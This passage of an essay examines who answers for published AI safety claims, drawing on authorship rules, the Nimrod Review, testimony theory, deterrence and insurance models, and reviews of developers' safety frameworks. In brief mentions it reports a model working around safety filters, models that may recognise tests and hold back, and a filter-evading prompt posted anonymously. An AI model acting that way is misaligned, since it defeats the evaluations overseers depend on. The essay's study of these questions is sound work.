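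Medical journals ask for roughly this. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), requires each author to have contributed substantially to the work, helped to draft or review the text, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work. The committee explains the last condition as a duty to ensure that someone investigates and resolves questions about accuracy or integrity. An author should also be able to identify which co-authors are responsible for particular parts. A heart surgeon on a large trial can do both without being able to redo the statistics.

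The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors doesn't let AI tools count as authors. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* points out that AI can produce authoritative-sounding text that is wrong, incomplete or biased, and makes people responsible for checking it. The exclusion also fits the committee's general rule that authors must agree to be accountable for the work. A language model could produce a sentence agreeing to this, but it could not be relied on to answer questions about the data two years later.

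Habgood-Coote objects that the committee's rule assumes one kind of collaboration. If one group designed a study, another wrote it up and a third approved it, nobody meets all four conditions and the paper has no author. He would replace authors with four roles: contributors, who did some of the work; writers, who produced the text; a spokesperson, who coordinates replies to criticism and decisions about retraction; and a guarantor, who vouches for every claim. His own paper lists about forty contributors, but he is its only writer, spokesperson and guarantor.

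These roles would suit a system card better than authorship does. The agency that supplied callers for the pharmacy trial could be listed as a contributor without vouching for the error rate. Someone at the company would have to act as spokesperson, and someone as guarantor. Habgood-Coote accepts that a very large collaboration may have nobody who can guarantee everything. The project can then leave the guarantor role empty, make someone do enough extra work to fill it, or appoint a group. If a developer left it empty, readers would at least learn that nobody at the company was prepared to vouch for the whole document.

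### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to lead an independent review. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and that a hot duct had ignited it. The design flaws dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

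Several organisations had a recent chance to find those flaws. Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. The defence manufacturer BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the executive summary, in which Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He believed that proper care would have revealed the fire risk and saved the aircraft.

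Because the Nimrod had flown for 30 years, people involved in the work assumed it was safe anyway and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fire hazard from the duct was both. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE gave its customer the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

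The ministry's team, which was the customer, could have found out by reading the reports. But it had given the project to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision, and it signed off BAE's work without checking it properly. It later classed the duct hazard as tolerable. In Haddon-Cave's words, the team had "outsourced its thinking". QinetiQ sent a badly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting and then signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

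Many people signed the Nimrod's safety case, but they had relied on one another. An AI developer could fall into the same habits. If its earlier models caused no disaster, the next safety case may feel like a formality, and a manager may assume that outside testers checked something they were never asked to examine.

Haddon-Cave could nevertheless work out who had done what. He held BAE and the ministry's team substantially responsible for the failed safety case, and QinetiQ partly responsible. He also criticised ten people by name, eight of whom had worked on the safety case (three BAE managers, three members of the ministry's team and two QinetiQ managers). The other two were successive heads of the Defence Logistics Organisation, which had been under pressure to cut its output costs by 20% in five years. The Independent reported that both were of four-star rank. Haddon-Cave wrote that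 he had named people only where he thought it "necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest" (quoted in SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*).

BAE responded that nobody would ever conclusively determine the cause of the accident, and QinetiQ said it would study and learn from the report, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. BAE's point about the cause does not answer the criticism of the handover meetings, because a company can mislead its customer about unfinished work whether or not an accident follows. The Defence Secretary apologised on behalf of the ministry and the RAF in the Ministry of Defence's *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review* (2009). The government also set up an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, which Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement organisation,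 considers one of the review's most significant results.

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but produce them in-house and make them shorter and more relevant. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists "home-grown" among his six principles for improving them. For an AI developer, this would mean that the people who run a system should write the argument for its safety, even if contractors supply some of the evidence. Those people may also be the ones who most want to release the system, so an independent check would still be necessary, and QinetiQ's failure shows that the checker has to be accountable too.

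### Producers that are not firms

Some of the evidence in a safety claim comes from producers that customers can't sue and no board can dismiss. Suppose that researchers at twelve universities write a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) on drug interactions. A year later, the grant has ended, half of the researchers have moved on, and a pharmacist discovers that thirty of the answers are wrong. Each researcher can defend a few questions, but nobody has the authority to publish a corrected version. A consortium like this needs a maintainer more than a theory of group belief. Habgood-Coote's spokesperson is close to a maintainer, since the role mainly concerns what happens after publication.

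It is easier to tell who answers for a government institute's work. The UK's AI Security Institute belongs to a government department, so ministers can be questioned about it in Parliament. But that gives a hospital that relied on one of its findings no direct way to demand a correction. The institute may also be unable to answer some questions without revealing a developer's secrets or describing a dangerous technique.

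If a group is anonymous or has dissolved, there may be nobody to ask about its work. Other people can still examine the work if the group published its questions and methods. A developer that cites the group's test in its own system card also takes on some responsibility for answering questions about it. The developer can say that it is only reporting another group's score, but if it concludes from the score that its model is safe, it is making its own assertion, which on Marsili's account it has to defend.

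AI systems now also produce some of these claims. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings. The figure matters for safety because AI that speeds up AI research is one of the dangers developers test for.

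There are good reasons to use a model as a rater, since it can read far more records than a team of people and apply the same instructions to all of them. But it may also repeat the same mistake thousands of times, and if it resembles the model whose work it is rating, it may share that model's blind spots. It might, for example, credit Claude with leading a project in which an engineer made the important decision over lunch. Asking the rater to explain its score would help only a little, because the explanation is another output and may not describe what produced the score.

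People at Anthropic decided what "leads" means, which records the models would see and whether the ratings were good enough to publish, and they can answer for those decisions. An outsider could reasonably ask them to have people rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' scores, and to publish how often the people and the models disagreed. Low agreement would show that the 26% depended heavily on who was rating, though not whether the people or the models were right.

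A contributor can receive credit for a document without being accountable for it. Habgood-Coote says it isn't obvious that only humans should receive credit for research, and mentions a paper that lists several bonobos as authors. Under his scheme, a developer could list an AI grader as a contributor, which would help readers understand how the result was produced. The guarantor would still have to be a person or an organisation that can bear the consequences of being wrong.

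### Three remedies

One remedy is to give each important claim a named owner. The owner of the pharmacy figure would have access to the recordings, know which calls the engineer had discarded, and be able to withdraw the number. An owner who couldn't change the claim would only be there to take the blame for it. Someone also needs to own the overall conclusion, because separate owners may miss problems that involve more than one claim. The biology team and the team that builds the filters could each be right about its own work even if nobody had tested the two together.

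An executive can take responsibility for the whole document by signing it. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify that they have reviewed each periodic financial report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact. A similar certificate for a system card would give executives a reason to ask awkward questions before publication. The Nimrod case shows that a signature gives little assurance when the signer has not read the work. Executives couldn't check every evaluation themselves, but they could record whom they asked, what doubts they heard, and why they went ahead.

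The third remedy is a published procedure for corrections. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on how AI developers report evaluations and proposes a short standard format. Each card would list the tests, the scores and the test conditions, name any outside evaluator, and link to that evaluator's report on the same version of the model. Readers would also have a form for challenging a claim and would know which team had to respond. Dhar and colleagues want developers to publish their criteria for reviewing challenges and their deadlines for replies, and to correct the claim or run further tests when a challenge proves right.

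Dhar and colleagues tried the format on three models. The cards for two small ones, OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, have no entry for an outside risk assessment, and the Qwen card has no safety results either. A blank space in a standard format is easier to notice than an omission from a 200-page document. But the format is preliminary, and a developer could publish a form and ignore the submissions. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that somebody would have to enforce such reporting.

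A correction procedure is probably the most useful measure for outsiders, because they can use it without knowing how the company works. It would help the pharmacies only if someone inside the company had the recordings and the authority to act on them, so each claim needs an owner. An executive's signature adds pressure to set up the procedure and assign the owner.

### Scapegoats and shields

Naming people has dangers. *A Tech Blame Game* warns that searching for one culprit can hide serious faults in a group and be unfair to the person chosen. An evaluator who expects to be blamed may write vaguer claims or keep quiet about a mistake nobody else has noticed. Evaluators who work on biological weapons or hacking may have reason to keep their names out of public documents. International rules for civil aviation separate accident investigation from blame, partly so that people will tell investigators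 the truth.

Naming only the firm may leave shareholders to pay the fine while the managers who ignored a warning keep their jobs or take similar ones elsewhere. When National Semiconductor took all the blame as a company, no individual had a reason to behave differently next time. Some claimants already name individuals, including a chief executive in a Florida lawsuit.

Haddon-Cave's approach is the better one for serious failures. He blamed both organisations and individuals, explained what each had done, and traced the causes up to the people who had set the budgets. He rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier" approach to safety, and attributed the fundamental problems to structure, culture and procedure. He also recommended a "just culture", which in aviation usually means that staff can report honest mistakes without punishment but remain answerable for reckless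 conduct. But his approach required a long investigation, which came after fourteen people had died.

A developer can name someone to answer for an everyday claim without deciding whom to blame. The owner of the pharmacy figure should expect to explain it on the day a customer complains. Whether she or her managers deserve blame is a separate question, and settling it may require protection for whistleblowers. If she has reason to fear harassment, the company could publish her role and give her name to its board or a regulator. When she leaves, someone else has to take responsibility for the figure, because the pharmacies may still be relying on it.

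## Should a safety claim be relied on only if its producer can answer for it?

A pharmacy chain that wants to buy the telephone assistant has only the maker's figure for how often callers will hear a wrong dose, and it can't repeat the trial before it signs. It could decide to trust the figure only if somebody can make the maker answer for it. This rule is the accountability condition. Some philosophers think a speaker's readiness to answer for her words is what gives other people a reason to believe her. Others think this readiness is irrelevant, and that what matters is how often claims of that kind turn out to be true.

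### Two versions of the condition

Relying on a claim means acting on it without checking it, in a way that will go badly if the claim is false. The pharmacies rely on the error rate if they let the assistant take calls at night with no pharmacist listening. If a pharmacist hears every call, the pharmacies aren't relying on the error rate, even if their managers believe it.

Under the strong form of the condition, nobody should rely on a published safety claim unless someone can make its producer answer for it. Under the graded form, the harder it is to make the producer answer, the less people should rely on the claim. Only the graded form allows good evidence from elsewhere to make up for a producer who can't be made to answer.

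A producer needs four things before it can answer for a safety claim. It has to be identifiable, so that the pharmacies know where to send a complaint and nobody can reply that some other party made the claim. It has to have kept records, because a firm that deleted its recordings of the staged calls can't explain its figure, even if it apologises. It needs the power to correct the claim, which the twelve universities lacked when their benchmark had thirty wrong answers. It also needs enough assets to bear the consequences of a mistake, since a firm with nothing to lose risks nothing by explaining one.

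All four come in degrees. A start-up with perfect records and 50,000 dollars in the bank can explain everything but compensate almost nobody, while a rich developer with poor records has the opposite problem. Anyone who adopts the strong form has to decide how much of each is enough, and any cut-off will look arbitrary. A firm that can answer may still decline to, so someone outside it also needs the power to demand an answer through a contract, a statute or a court.

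### The speaker's guarantee

The main philosophical support for the condition comes from the assurance view of testimony, which distinguishes telling someone something from leaving evidence for them to find. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry on the subject, gives the example of a fingerprint at an ice cream shop, which is evidence that a person was there whether or not she meant to leave it. An assurance, however, has to be intentional. In Richard Moran's version, set out in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, a speaker explicitly assumes responsibility for the truth of her statement, and by doing so makes it a reason to believe what she says.

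*Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) describes telling someone something as inviting them to trust you. A man looks as if he needs to know the time, and a woman tells him that it is noon. If he treats her words as no reason to believe it, she can fairly feel slighted, unless he doubts her watch. A stranger who overheard and ignored her would not have slighted her, because she had not invited the stranger's trust. In return for the man's trust, she takes on a duty to support what she said. If someone challenges him about the time, he is entitled to ask her for a reason, and if she has none, she has culpably misled him.

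Hinchman points out that a speaker can avoid this burden by asserting what she wants someone to believe indirectly, so that he can't treat it as something she told him. A developer does much the same if it announces that a model is its safest yet, then says in its terms of use that customers must not rely on anything it publishes. If Hinchman is right, a developer that uses this disclaimer to avoid questions about its claim also withdraws its invitation to trust the claim, and readers lose whatever reason to believe it that the invitation gave them.

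The assurance view also explains what Nickel, in *Assurance views of testimony*, calls epistemic buck-passing. Suppose Frost tells you that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library, and Macy asks how you know. You can send Macy to Frost, who ought to have had grounds for saying it, rather than search the shelves yourself. Similarly, a hospital manager who believed a model was safe because the developer said so in its system card may send an inspector to the developer. But if the developer has dissolved, or the claim came from an anonymous group, she has nobody to send the inspector to and has to justify the belief herself, as she would if it were based on any other evidence.

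Nickel also argues from incentives. A speaker who knows that people may demand her reasons will take more care to say only what she can support. This makes her more reliable, and her listeners can infer this, which gives them an additional reason to believe her. The argument requires only that speakers dislike being caught making claims they can't support, not that assurances provide a special kind of reason that nothing else does. It supports the graded form because the pressure on a speaker can vary in strength.

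*The Epistemology of Collective Testimony*, a paper about statements by groups, extends the assurance view to groups that open themselves to rebuke. The extended view suits companies because, like Marsili's definition of group assertion, it doesn't depend on whether they have beliefs.

#### What the guarantee covers

People can assert something without inviting others to rely on it, as a student does when answering an exam question. Krista Lawlor, whose account Nickel describes, thinks that an assurance commits the speaker to having ruled out the reasonable alternatives, so that listeners can stop inquiring, at least for now. By that standard, before a developer assures the public that its model lacks a dangerous ability, it must rule out, among other things, that the model recognised the test and held back. "Our tests found no such ability" is a weaker claim, and readers should notice which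 of the two a developer is making. Anthropic's admission that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes narrows what it is guaranteeing, and is more useful to readers than a confident sentence without the admission.

A guarantee also has to suit the person who receives it. In another of Lawlor's examples, Serena assures Henrik that the leftovers in the refrigerator are still edible. Nickel imagines that Henrik could instead read her beliefs with a brain-wave detector. He would learn that she thinks the food is edible by her standards, but he may have had food poisoning recently and want stricter ones. If Serena takes this into account before she speaks, he can learn from her assurance that she thinks the food is safe enough for him. A leaked memo is like the detector, since it shows only that a developer's staff thought the model safe enough for their purposes. A system card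 written for the whole world has some of the same weakness, because it isn't tailored to any one reader's needs. A children's hospital would do better to ask the developer for an assurance about using the model in its own wards.

It is less clear who can hold the developer to its guarantee. According to Nickel, Benjamin McMyler thinks that only the intended audience receives the special reason to believe, and that bystanders can treat the statement only as evidence. Lawlor gives bystanders the same right to challenge the speaker as the intended audience, and Nickel sees no need to deny it to them. Lawlor's view is better for safety claims, because a rule that let only readers complain would exclude people who were hurt but never read the claim. A caller who hears a wrong dose from a pharmacy, for example, has probably never read the firm's published figure. She relied on the pharmacy, which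 relied on the firm.

### Reliability without a guarantor

Jennifer Lackey's main objection to the assurance view is also about a bystander. In her example, your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn eavesdrops. She is as good a judge of testimony as you are, she knows as much about your friend, and neither of you has any reason to doubt what he says. Your friend assured only you, but that doesn't seem to make your belief any better justified than hers.

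Lackey is right about belief. You can complain if the shop is shut and Evelyn can't, but that right, though valuable, gives you no better reason than she has to believe the shop is open. Suppose that two hospitals read the same system card, and only one has a contract under which the developer must answer for the card's claims. A dangerous model is dangerous in both hospitals, and if the contract made the developer test more carefully, both benefit. So a reader deciding whether to rely on a claim should ask whether anybody can make the producer answer for it, not only whether she can.

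Testimonial reliabilists go further than Lackey's example requires, holding that a belief based on testimony is justified if the processes that produced it are reliable. These processes include how the speaker finds things out and how the listener spots liars. If reliabilists are right, a source could be excellent even if it answers to nobody.

#### The Wikipedia case

Wikipedia looks like such a source. In *Wikipedia and the Epistemology of Testimony* (2009), Deborah Tollefsen asked whether the encyclopaedia testifies to anything and, if so, whether the testimony comes from individual editors or the whole community. Many editors use pseudonyms, and the site's general disclaimer offers no guarantee that its content is valid. The strong form of the condition is too strict, because it would rule out relying on Wikipedia even for the boiling point of ethanol, and articles on such subjects are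 usually right.

But Wikipedia does have two of the four things a producer needs in order to answer for a claim. Each article has a public history of every change and a page where readers can dispute it, and on most articles a reader who finds a mistake can correct it in a minute. Few companies keep such open records or make correction so easy. Wikipedia lacks the other two, an identifiable author and someone who would face consequences for a mistake. So the case counts against the strong form but fits the graded form quite well.

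The process also depends on how many people read the article. An error about ethanol won't last long, but one about a minor bishop may stay up for years. Errors in a developer's test of an unreleased model may also last, because hardly anyone outside the firm is in a position to notice them.

#### Tests that anyone can repeat

Sometimes the reader doesn't need to know who made a claim. If someone using a false name posts a prompt that gets past a model's safety filter, the developer can try it immediately. If a research group tests a model that anyone can download and publishes its questions, code and settings, other groups can rerun the test.

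A defender of the strong form could reply that people who repeat a test are relying on their own results rather than on the claim. That is true, but few readers repeat the test. Most assume that somebody would have objected by now if the result were wrong, so they are relying on strangers who answer to nobody. Their assumption is sound only if some of those strangers actually ran the test, and making the code available doesn't ensure that anyone did. Repeating a test also doesn't fix flaws in its design. Anyone who reran the pharmacy trial with the same staged calls, all on clear lines, would get the same misleadingly low error rate.

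#### Statements that hurt the speaker

People don't often invent facts that damage them. Federal courts in the United States normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. But when the speaker is unavailable to testify, and so can't be questioned, they make an exception for a statement so damaging to her own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it. If a claim could be relied on only when its producer can answer for it, courts would have to ignore such statements.

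By the same logic, readers have better reason to believe Anthropic when it reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters than when it reports something reassuring. But developers' interests are not always obvious. A firm that announces its model is dangerously good at hacking is also announcing that the model is good at programming, and a firm that admits small faults may earn trust that makes readers more likely to believe a large reassurance later. By publishing a figure for how often the misconduct happened, Anthropic both admitted it and reassured readers that it was rare.

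#### Answerable and wrong

A claim can be false even if its producer can answer for it. Nickel describes the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel, a dean at his university, who was exposed in 2011 for basing much of his work on fraudulent data. Colleagues and doctoral students who had no part in the fraud had believed him. He would probably have met the accountability condition, because he was well trained, journals had vetted his papers, and he had a reputation to lose.

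Stapel was lying, but a sincere producer can mislead people just as badly. The maker of the pharmacy assistant might be easy to find, keep complete records, correct its figure promptly and compensate everyone, but callers would still have heard far more wrong doses than it had claimed. Nickel concludes that where standards are high, as in science, people need substantial independent checks before they rely on testimony, and that assurance then matters much less. Claims about biological weapons surely call for standards that high.

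Reliabilists also face a difficulty, and it supports the graded form. In another case from the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry, Rebecca tells you that traffic is bad on one motorway and Umar tells you that another is clear. Rebecca is reliable and Umar is not, but you have no reason to trust one over the other. It would be odd to say that you are justified in believing her and not him. Someone reading two developers' system cards may be in the same position if one firm tests carefully and the other doesn't, but the documents look alike.

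Reliability may be what makes a safety claim worth relying on, but readers can't see it directly. They can sometimes see that a firm has put a named person in charge of a figure, has corrected earlier mistakes, and would lose a lot of money if the figure were false. These facts are evidence of reliability, though better evidence can outweigh them. If people treat them that way, it is sound to rely more on a claim the more its producer can answer for it.

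### How far should a claim move a reader?

A small calculation makes this more exact. Suppose that a reader thinks, before a developer publishes anything, that there is a 0.8 probability that its new model is safe. The developer always says "safe" when the model is safe. When the model is unsafe, the developer still says "safe" with probability q. Out of 1,000 such models, 800 are safe and all of them get the claim. The other 200 are unsafe, and 200 × q of them get the claim as well. By Bayes' rule, once the reader has seen the claim, her belief that the model is safe should be

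0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2q).

| q: chance that the firm calls an unsafe model safe | Unsafe models among those called safe | Belief after the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 of 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 100 of 900 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 820 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 2 of 802 | 0.998 |

When q is 1, the developer says "safe" whatever the truth is, so the reader learns nothing and stays 80% confident. When q is 0.1, the claim removes most of her doubt.

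Penalties and independent checks both work by lowering q. Suppose a firm starts with a q of 0.5. A penalty could deter it enough to cut q to 0.1. Alternatively, the firm could behave as before while an outside tester examines every claim before publication, stopping 80% of the false ones and none of the true ones. False claims would then reach the public at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. Either way, the reader should be about 98% confident in a published safety claim. The strong form wrongly treats penalties as the only way to lower q. Admissions are more credible still, because this firm never calls a safe model unsafe, so the reader can be certain when it announces that a model is unsafe.

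Honest mistakes limit what penalties for lying can achieve. Suppose the developer's tests miss the danger in 30% of unsafe models, and when the tests do find it, the developer hides the result half the time. Then q is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.65, and the reader's belief should be 0.86. If penalties stopped the developer from ever hiding a result, q would fall to 0.3 and her belief would rise to 0.93. It could rise further only if the tests improved. A penalty for careless testing might help, and so might an outside tester who used different tests from the developer's.

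How confident a reader needs to be depends on what she plans to do. If relying on an unsafe model would do 10 times as much harm as relying on a safe one would do good, she should rely on the model only when the odds that it is safe are better than 10 to 1. After the claim, those odds are 4/q to 1, so q has to be below 0.4. If the harm would be 100 times the benefit, q has to be below 0.04. If a developer's q is 0.1, its claim therefore gives a hospital enough reason to use the model to tidy up letters, but perhaps not to advise on doses.

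These numbers are invented. Nobody knows q for any real developer, and two readers who start with different beliefs about a model will still disagree after reading the same claim. A reader who started at 0.5 would reach only 0.91 if q were 0.1.

### When does a penalty deter a false claim?

A penalty lowers q only if lying stops being worthwhile. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, give a simple model of when that happens. They designed it for AI agents that negotiate with each other, but the reasoning carries over to a developer that knows its model is unsafe. The firm gains V if it calls the model safe and nobody finds out. If somebody does find out, it forgoes that gain and loses L. Let p be the probability of detection. Lying then brings in (1 − p)V − pL on average, while telling the truth brings in nothing, if the two reports cost the same to produce. Lying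 does not pay if

p ≥ V / (V + L).

Suppose a false claim would earn the firm 100 million dollars. If the firm would lose 1 million dollars when caught, the required probability of detection is 100/101, so outsiders would have to catch about 99% of false claims. If it would lose 900 million dollars, they would need to catch only 10%, which an inspector could do by examining one claim in five and exposing half of the false ones she examined. The lower legislators cap the penalty for a false claim, therefore, the larger the share of false claims inspectors have to catch.

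An honest report may cost more than a false one, because it requires real tests, while a firm can make up a result for almost nothing. If honesty costs D more than lying, the required probability of detection rises to (V + D)/(V + L). (Bańka and Chudziak's printed inequality reverses the two costs, but this version follows from their payoffs.) An extra cost of 20 million dollars raises the required probability from 10% to 12%. With the same extra cost and the 1 million dollar loss, even certain detection is not enough to deter lying.

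The timing of detection matters more. In the model, a firm that is caught never receives its gain, as when a buyer discovers the lie before signing. With a published safety claim, the discovery may come after a year of sales. If the firm keeps that money, the expected gain from lying is V − pL, and the probability of detection needed to deter it becomes V/L. For a loss of 900 million dollars this is about 11%, so little changes. But even a certain loss of 1 million dollars will not deter a firm that keeps the 100 million it earned, so a small penalty works only if somebody also takes back the profits.

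#### What the model leaves out

Damage to a firm's reputation can make L much larger than any fine. If exposure would also cost the firm 200 million dollars in lost customers, the 1 million dollar penalty becomes a loss of 201 million, and the required detection rate drops from 99% to about 33%. The threat of this damage works best on firms that expect to stay in business for a long time and whose customers could go elsewhere. It does little to deter a start-up that is about to run out of money, because a false claim may be its last chance to survive.

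The calculation also assumes that the firm knows the truth. A developer that sincerely believes its model is safe isn't weighing V against L, so no value of L will change what it says. A heavy penalty for honest error could lead it to run more tests before publishing, but could also lead it to publish vaguer claims, which are harder to prove false.

The developer could also publish nothing. A penalty that applies only to false statements makes silence more attractive, and a larger penalty strengthens that effect. Bańka and Chudziak ran a simulation in which an AI trader proposed deals to an AI risk manager. When the trader submitted borderline deals without claims the manager could check, approvals collapsed, even though those deals complied with the rules. When the trader included checkable claims, the manager approved more of the borderline deals and still let through few bad deals, even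 when audits were rare.

That result depends partly on Bańka and Chudziak's rule that the manager rejected doubtful deals if the trader had not supplied claims to check. Hospitals and pharmacies follow no such rule, and many people use AI models without having read anything about their safety. Penalties for false claims therefore have to come with a duty to publish, or with buyers who refuse to sign until they have seen the evidence.

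### When the firm cannot pay

So far we have assumed that a court or regulator can set the firm's loss L at any amount, but a firm can't lose more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) calls parties "judgment proof" if they can't pay in full what they legally owe, and says that firms as well as individuals can be judgment proof. Suppose a false claim would bring in 2 billion dollars if undetected, and the firm's assets are worth 500 million. A court can order the firm to pay 10 billion, but it will still lose only 500 million, so lying pays unless outsiders detect at least 80% of false claims.

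The problem also affects firms that never lie. Shavell found that people with limited assets take too little care to prevent accidents. Suppose a developer could spend 20 million dollars on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a 10 billion dollar disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard prevents 50 million dollars of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But if the developer has only 1 billion dollars, it can't lose more than that, so the safeguard reduces its own expected loss by only 0.5% of 1 billion, or 5 million dollars. A firm that cared only about money would leave the safeguard out, and might honestly report that it had judged the remaining risk acceptable.

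A company can further limit what victims could recover by putting its most dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets. A high market value doesn't guarantee that a company could pay damages, because the disaster that led to the lawsuits would probably also wipe out much of that value.

Whether a firm is judgment proof depends on the size of the possible harm as well as on its wealth. The maker of the pharmacy assistant might be unable to pay for a single death. A frontier developer could pay for many, but no company could pay for a pandemic. So for the worst dangers that developers test for, every firm fails the fourth requirement for being able to answer. The strong form then implies that nobody should ever rely on a company's claim about catastrophic risk. The graded form implies that fines and damages provide little support for such claims, and that readers need other evidence, above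 all from checks that happen before release. A regulator's power to stop a release and the threat of prison for an executive who lies still work on a firm that could never pay for the harm.

#### What insurance can add

Governments deal with a common version of this problem by making drivers buy insurance. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) compares that remedy with a rule that anyone who engages in a risky activity must own a minimum amount of assets. Either requirement can improve a firm's decisions about whether to engage in the activity and how careful to be. Either can also shut out firms with few assets whose work would have been worthwhile, which in AI might include a small laboratory with a good safety record.

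Compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful if the insurer can observe how careful they are. An insurer of the pharmacy assistant could listen to the staged calls, ask about the discarded recordings, and charge less if a pharmacist reviewed every answer about doses. It would have more reason than most readers to ask awkward questions, because its own money would be at stake. If the insurer can't observe the firm's care, insurance tends to make the firm less careful, because the premium is the same either way and the insurer pays for accidents. Shavell finds that a minimum asset rule may be better in that case.

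For the dangers that most worry frontier developers, insurers may be in that second position. They have no long history of claims to set prices from, and they can't judge a developer's care without knowing whether its tests revealed everything the model could do, which the developer itself may not know. Policies also have upper limits, so insurance increases the amount victims can recover but would not fully cover a catastrophe. And because liability policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, an insurer may refuse to pay a customer who proves that the developer lied.

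If a pharmacy chain learns that the assistant's maker has $10 million of insurance, it knows there is money for the first few injured callers. It learns something about the error rate only if the insurer listened to the recordings before setting the premium.

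## Can outsiders tell whether a firm's published claims hold?

Few people who read a safety claim can examine the evidence behind it. They have the developer's documents and, if the model is on sale, whatever they can learn by using it. From these they can usually tell whether a developer has explained a claim and sometimes whether it has kept a promise, but rarely whether a reported result is true. Four groups have reviewed the documents systematically, and they mostly assessed disclosure.

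### Marks for promises

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each framework against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% if it gives sparse details, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than tentative ones such as "we may consider".

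Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had shown on each criterion, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median was 20%. For instance, only the Emirati company G42 had a dedicated risk committee of managers, and only OpenAI and Naver had well-defined oversight by a board committee.

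These scores measure only whether a framework contains a commitment, so a developer could earn marks for a weak one, such as a threshold set too high to catch anything, or for one it doesn't keep. The standard is deliberately demanding, as it draws on practices that aviation had decades to develop. The whole team worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers and had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The team disclosed this and published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether G42 earned its marks.

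A different group looked for evidence that companies had done what they promised. Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as outside testing and the protection of model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. (The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. None of the other five companies scored above two-thirds, so the higher figure is impossible.)

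A zero meant that the researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, had not found enough public evidence. The company might still have kept its word, since most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a company has good reason not to describe in detail how it guards its weights.

The scores could also be too generous. Many companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images because they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitment mentioned only "protecting children", so Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 76% of the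 time. The team blamed vague wording for much of the disagreement.

### Grades for practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to cover what companies do as well as what they promise. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence the institute had collected under 37 indicators by 3 June 2026. The highest overall grade was a C+. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic got 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. One sentence in the index gives OpenAI a C+, but its table gives a C. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how far they disagreed.

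Part of the index measures behaviour, including models' results on safety tests designed by outside groups, such as researchers at Stanford, and the companies' record of serious incidents. For much of the rest, the institute relies on the companies' own accounts and concedes that it "must assume official reports are truthful".

The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and one of its reviewers runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The index's indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled. A company can therefore lose marks over a disagreement about policy. The index also uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks, so it gives little independent support to SaferAI's ranking.

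| Company | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | C+ |
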